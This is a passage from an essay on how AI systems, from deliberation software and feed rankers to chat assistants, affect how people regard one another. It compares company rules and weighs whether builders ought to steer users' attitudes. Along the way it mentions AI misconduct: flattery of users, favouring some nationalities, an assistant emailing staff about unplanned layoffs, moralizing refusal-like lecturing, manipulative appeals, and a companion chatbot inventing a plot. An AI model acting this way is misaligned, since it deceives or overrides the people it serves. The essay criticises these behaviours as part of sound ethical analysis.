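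Software can also run a meeting in which people talk to each other. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform that more than 30,000 people have used. Groups of about 8 to 15 talk online while the software manages the speaking order and the agenda. It privately encourages quiet members to speak, sometimes by suggesting an argument that the group has neglected. In a Finnish trial, Kimmo Grönlund and colleagues randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform without a human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three formats. A later audio-only trial in Nepal had mostly similar results.

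These trials make it plausible that software can replace the moderator, at least for changing opinions, but leave open whether it can replace the rest of the event. Gelauff and colleagues have not managed to reproduce the friendliness that develops over coffee and shared meals. If participants' regard for one another grows mainly during that informal time, an online meeting could produce the same votes but less of that regard.

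AI can also intervene in a conversation one message at a time. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an experiment in which 1,574 people with different views on gun control argued in an online chat. The language model GPT-3 suggested kinder wordings for messages they were about to send, and they accepted two-thirds of the suggestions. Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who ran the experiment, reported in 2023 that the suggestions improved the conversations without changing anyone's position on guns. But a reader who feels respected may be responding to wording that a machine suggested. If people come to suspect this, they will be less able to judge from a stranger's kind words what he thinks of them.

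### Ranking what people see

Few people will sign up for a mediated debate, but billions use social media, where software decides which posts they see first. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether changing the order of posts would affect how Americans feel about the other party. They built a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X without the company's help.

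A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four counted as hostile. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added more to other participants' feeds. Control groups kept their normal feeds. In all, 1,256 people finished the study.

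| Change to the feed | Exposure to hostile posts | Warmth toward the other party (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | 91% lower | 2.1 degrees higher |
| Hostile posts added | 23% higher | 2.5 degrees lower |

Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, and those who saw more hostile posts reported more, but these differences were gone by the final survey. The researchers detected no change in how long people spent on X or how often they reposted. They last measured warmth the day after the experiment ended, so they could not tell whether the change persisted. They also recruited people whose feeds contained a fair amount of politics.

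Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer and larger test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. For six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X with either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One favored compassionate and thoughtful posts, and another also demoted insults and outrage. A third added posts that defied stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans, a fourth chose political posts that both parties would value, and the last added news from reliable sources.

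On average, the altered feeds lowered an index of partisan hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. With an effect that small, a randomly chosen person with an altered feed would be less hostile than one with a normal feed only about 50.8% of the time. Participants trusted people in general slightly more, but the researchers found no effect on empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

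Part of the drop in hostility came from people liking their own party less. The index falls when the gap between people's feelings toward the parties narrows, even if they feel no warmer toward their opponents. Someone who has only become colder toward his own party has not gained any regard for other people.

Stray and colleagues argue that a small effect can still be worth having, because a platform can keep applying it to everyone. They contrast this with one-time treatments, whose effects have been larger but may not last or be practical to produce on a large scale. They also expect a bigger effect if a whole platform changed, since politicians and journalists would have a reason to write calmer posts. That is plausible, but it is untested because the participants' friends and the people they followed still used the ordinary feeds.

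A less hostile feed may also hide justified anger. The feed that demoted insults also demoted moral outrage, which people treated as disposable often have good reason to feel. A mother whose son died after the government pursued him over a false Robodebt claim is likely to sound angry when she posts about his death. If software shows her post to fewer people because of its tone, the feed becomes more pleasant, but the officials responsible can more easily ignore her.

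### Assistants that ask questions

A chatbot could also help someone examine his reasons for disregarding others. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers compare three roles for AI in moral life. AI could make moral decisions for people, or it could work out which option best fits a person's stated values, as Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu have proposed. The third role, which Lara and Deckers recommend, is to ask questions. In their view, someone who only receives answers doesn't get better at moral thinking, and a system that takes his values as given never leads him to question them.

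Their assistant would ask for evidence, raise considerations from different ethical theories, and point out unclear terms, contradictions and the user's biases. Suppose a farmer says that a decent employer gives sick workers the day off, but he docks the pay of migrant pickers who miss a day. The assistant could ask what makes the pickers different. If he replies that they are used to it, it could ask whether he would accept that reason from his own son's employer. He would have to draw the conclusion himself, as the voters in Miami did when canvassers asked about times when others had judged them.

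Lara and Deckers did not test their proposal, but *Beyond argumentation* has since tested a limited version, in which a chatbot prompted people to spell out the arguments for their positions. On gun restrictions related to mental health, people with extreme views who used the chatbot became more moderate than those who wrote down their thoughts or used AI to correct their grammar. This doesn't show that the chatbot changed how people regard one another, because someone can hold an extreme view about guns without having a low view of other people. Moderate views can also be wrong, such as the view in 1850 that slavery could continue but should not spread.

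It also matters who has to supply the opposing arguments. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), some participants defended their own side of an issue against an AI, and others had to argue against their own side. Hostility toward people on the other side fell more in the first group (d = 0.21), but even there, the advantage over a comparable task without AI was just short of statistical significance (P = 0.058).

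The farmer might also become consistent in the wrong way, by deciding that his local workers shouldn't get paid sick days either. An assistant that always asks about the pickers and never about the farm's debts steers him almost as surely as one that gives a verdict. And few people may choose an assistant that questions them, since users rate flattering chatbots more highly.

### What companies tell their models about other people

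Most people use general-purpose assistants, whose makers publish rules for how they should behave. Anthropic published a new version of its rules for Claude, which it calls a constitution, in January 2026. OpenAI has repeatedly revised its rules, called the Model Spec, including in December 2025. Both documents rank whose instructions the model should follow, with the company first, then businesses that build products with the model, then users. People who are affected by a request but aren't giving instructions have no place in that ranking, so any protection for them has to come from elsewhere in the rules.

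| Question | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Do other people's interests count? | Claude should care about people its actions affect, and weigh harm to them against the benefits of helping | Models should not cause serious harm to users or others; specific rules cover privacy, hateful content and dangerous information |
| Should the model speak for them? | In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side but not represent its interests | The model should voice concerns about a misguided plan, then help if the user still wants to go ahead and the request is within bounds |
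| May it steer the user's views? | Claude should not manipulate people or bypass their reason | The model should not pursue an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis |
| Should it lecture? | No, unless someone asks for moral guidance | No; it should avoid preaching |

The two companies differ mainly in how they protect outsiders. Anthropic asks Claude to keep caring about them throughout a task. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect everyone else. OpenAI relies more on limits that a model must not cross and leaves the user freer within them. A lawful but callous request falls within most of those limits, so under OpenAI's rules the protection of outsiders from such requests depends largely on the model's duty to voice concerns.

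Anthropic also wants Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself, but to be cautious about stepping in to prevent harm that nobody has asked it to address. Without that caution, an assistant might email employees about layoffs their manager had only begun to consider.

These rules describe what the companies intend, but training doesn't always achieve it. Leading models flattered users even though their makers' rules discouraged it. Neither company commits in its rules to finding out whether people who use its assistant come to care less about others.

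### A manager plans layoffs

Suppose a manager runs a warehouse with 200 workers, each costing the company $50,000 a year. Head office tells her to save $2 million, so she uploads records of pay, output and absences and asks an AI assistant to choose 40 people to lay off.

If the assistant simply does what the manager asks, it might sort the workers by output per dollar and return 40 names within seconds. Suppose nine of those people had low output because they were on sick leave after being injured at the warehouse. She won't find that out unless she checks. She can also tell herself that the software made the list, and she has had no reason to think about anyone on it.

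An assistant that lectures the manager would explain that unemployment harms families and urge her to reconsider. She already knows that, and she did not set the target. Kalla and Broockman think that people resist persuasion when they feel judged, and the manager can avoid being judged by using a spreadsheet next time. The lecture does nothing for the workers, who also lose any help the assistant might have given them.

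A better assistant would produce the ranking and add a few facts that the request left out. It could point out that nine people rank low because of sick leave, which may make the list unlawful as well as unfair. It could explain that about 12 workers leave in a normal year, so if another 10 accepted a voluntary package, she would need to dismiss only 18. It could add that after 40 departures, each remaining worker would handle 25% more orders. Then it could offer to draw up either plan.

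This reply brings in the interests of the injured, the 22 people who might not have to be dismissed, and those who stay. The manager can check each claim and still makes the decision. The assistant should also mention that voluntary packages cost money and that waiting for people to leave would delay the savings. If it left those facts out to protect jobs, it would be steering her by omission. It should also rank people only by criteria she can see, since language models have favored some nationalities when made to choose between lives.

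Both companies' rules seem to allow this kind of help. Its effect would depend on the manager. If she cares about her staff but has avoided thinking about them, the facts make them harder to ignore, and she may dismiss fewer people. If she regards them as disposable, she may act only on the legal warning, which would still help nine of them.

Researchers could test this by giving real managers the same exercise and assigning each manager one of the three assistants. They could count the compulsory layoffs in each group and ask how much of a real bonus each manager would give up to save one more job. If managers with the third assistant dismissed fewer people but gave up no more of the bonus, the assistant would have improved their plans without changing how much they cared.

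### Should builders try to change attitudes?

The third assistant gives the manager facts and leaves her attitude up to her. Some people want builders to go further and design AI that makes users care more about others. The argument for this has four steps.

1. AI affects how people regard one another, whether or not its builders intend it.
2. Builders are responsible for effects that they can foresee and could change at a reasonable cost.
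3. Some changes in how people regard one another are better than others, on grounds that people with very different moral views share.
4. So builders should design AI to bring about the better changes.

There is decent evidence for the first step, at least in the short term. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that people felt about 4 points warmer toward the other party after talking with an AI that took that party's side but agreed with them. An AI that took their own party's side but disagreed with them made them about 2 points cooler toward their own party. Effects can also arise without anyone planning them. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that ChatGPT made replies in online political discussions less hostile, but also moved them closer to the political leaning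 of the posts they answered.

If these effects are too small or too brief to create any duty, as a skeptic might argue, then trying to steer people's attitudes is probably not worthwhile either. But a small average effect can hide large effects on a few people. Hate radio in Rwanda, for example, may have worked mainly by persuading a few local leaders. Builders therefore have reason to look for unusually strong effects on some users, especially those who spend the most time with a chatbot.

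The second step is hard to deny, but responsibility for foreseeable harm doesn't by itself justify trying to improve people's character. A road engineer who can foresee that some drivers will crash should put up barriers, but her responsibility for crashes doesn't entitle her to make drivers more patient. Similarly, a company that knows its chatbot makes users less willing to apologize should fix the chatbot, but it doesn't follow that the company should set out to make users forgiving.

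A company that removes a harmful effect of its own product has a different measure of success from one that tries to produce an attitude it has chosen. If a company removes flattery from its chatbot, it has succeeded once users who describe a quarrel hear what the other person might say, even if they still conclude that they were right. If it trains the chatbot to make users feel warmly toward immigrants, it succeeds only when they come to feel that way.

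Feeds are a harder case because no way of ordering posts is neutral. A platform that promotes the posts that get the most clicks may already be making users more hostile. If it stops promoting posts that provoke anger, it removes an effect it caused. If it inserts posts chosen to break down stereotypes, it is trying to change users' attitudes, though perhaps for the better. Stray and colleagues tested both kinds of change and acknowledge that designing feeds to shift attitudes raises serious ethical questions.

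The third step is true of a minimum standard. A Catholic, a Kantian and a utilitarian can all agree, for different reasons, that everyone's death should count for something. The philosopher John Rawls called such agreement an overlapping consensus. This agreement is enough to justify building an assistant that doesn't describe people as vermin or leave the injured out of a layoff plan.

The agreement ends when people ask who counts, as with fetuses and animals, and what regard for them requires. A voter may believe that foreigners matter as much as citizens and still want fewer immigrants, because he thinks a country can run good schools and hospitals only for so many people. A chatbot that treated his vote as evidence of disregard would be taking a political side. The chatbot in Crabtree's trial argued for transgender rights, and a company that built this into an ordinary assistant would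 be promoting policies that people who reject cruelty still disagree about.

Even if everyone agreed on the direction, a few companies would set it for hundreds of millions of people who can't vote them out. The effect in Piccardi's experiment would be easy to reverse, because the software that identified hostile posts to hide could also find hostile posts to add. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X. If a platform's new owner changed the feed to lower users' regard for a minority, most users would probably not notice either.

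A company could reduce this danger by publishing what it steers users toward, letting them turn the steering off and allowing outsiders to check the effects. It could also ask the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting rules. But Americans can't consent on behalf of users in Kenya, and the people most at risk of being regarded as disposable may be a small minority whom the others can outvote, like the fifth member of the mediated group.

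Companies can't avoid all of this by doing nothing, because someone has to decide how an assistant answers the manager. But the argument justifies a weaker conclusion than its fourth step. Builders should look for and remove anything in their products that lowers regard for others, and keep to the widely shared minimum. They would need the user's agreement to aim for a particular attitude beyond that minimum, as when someone who wants to get along with his political opponents chooses an app designed to help him.

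### Giving reasons and manipulating

Builders also need to consider how an assistant influences people, because a user who has agreed to a goal may still object to the method. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. A manipulator usually has to hide his method because it would stop working if the victim saw it, whereas someone who gives reasons can do so openly, since the other person is supposed to weigh them.

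Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to draft a notice refusing to repair a tenant's heating. The assistant could give him reasons to make the repair by mentioning that the tenant has a baby and that the law requires a working heater. It would be manipulating him if it invented a story about a baby who froze to death, or if it waited until late at night to raise the subject because it had learned that he gives in when he is lonely. Either approach might get the heater fixed, but a landlord who discovers he was manipulated has reason to distrust the next appeal on a tenant's behalf, even an honest one.

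Emotion alone doesn't make an appeal manipulative. A true story about one immigrant's life can help a listener understand facts he had never pictured. The story misleads if the teller chose it because it is unusual and presents it as typical. True claims can also mislead when an AI makes dozens of them in one short conversation, because the listener has no time to check them or think of a reply. An assistant designed only to give reasons would make fewer claims, include the important ones on the other side and leave the user time to answer.

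The law forbids only the worst cases. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, in force for this purpose since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if four things are true. The techniques must:

- appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision;
- materially distort their behavior as a result;
- lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made;
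- cause significant harm to them or to others, or be reasonably likely to.

A company can break this rule without intending to distort anyone's behavior, because the ban covers a system's effects as well as its objectives. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behavior in ways that cause such harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

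Article 5 also restricts how institutions treat people. Nobody may use AI to score people on their social behavior or personality if the score leads to unfavorable treatment that is in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer in the EU therefore couldn't use software that looks for unhappiness in workers' faces to decide whom to dismiss.

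Article 5 would probably cover a companion chatbot that invented evidence of a plot by a user's neighbors and drove him to attack one of them. It would probably not cover a feed that made millions of users two degrees colder toward immigrants, because it would be very hard to identify a decision the feed had distorted or a significant harm that resulted.
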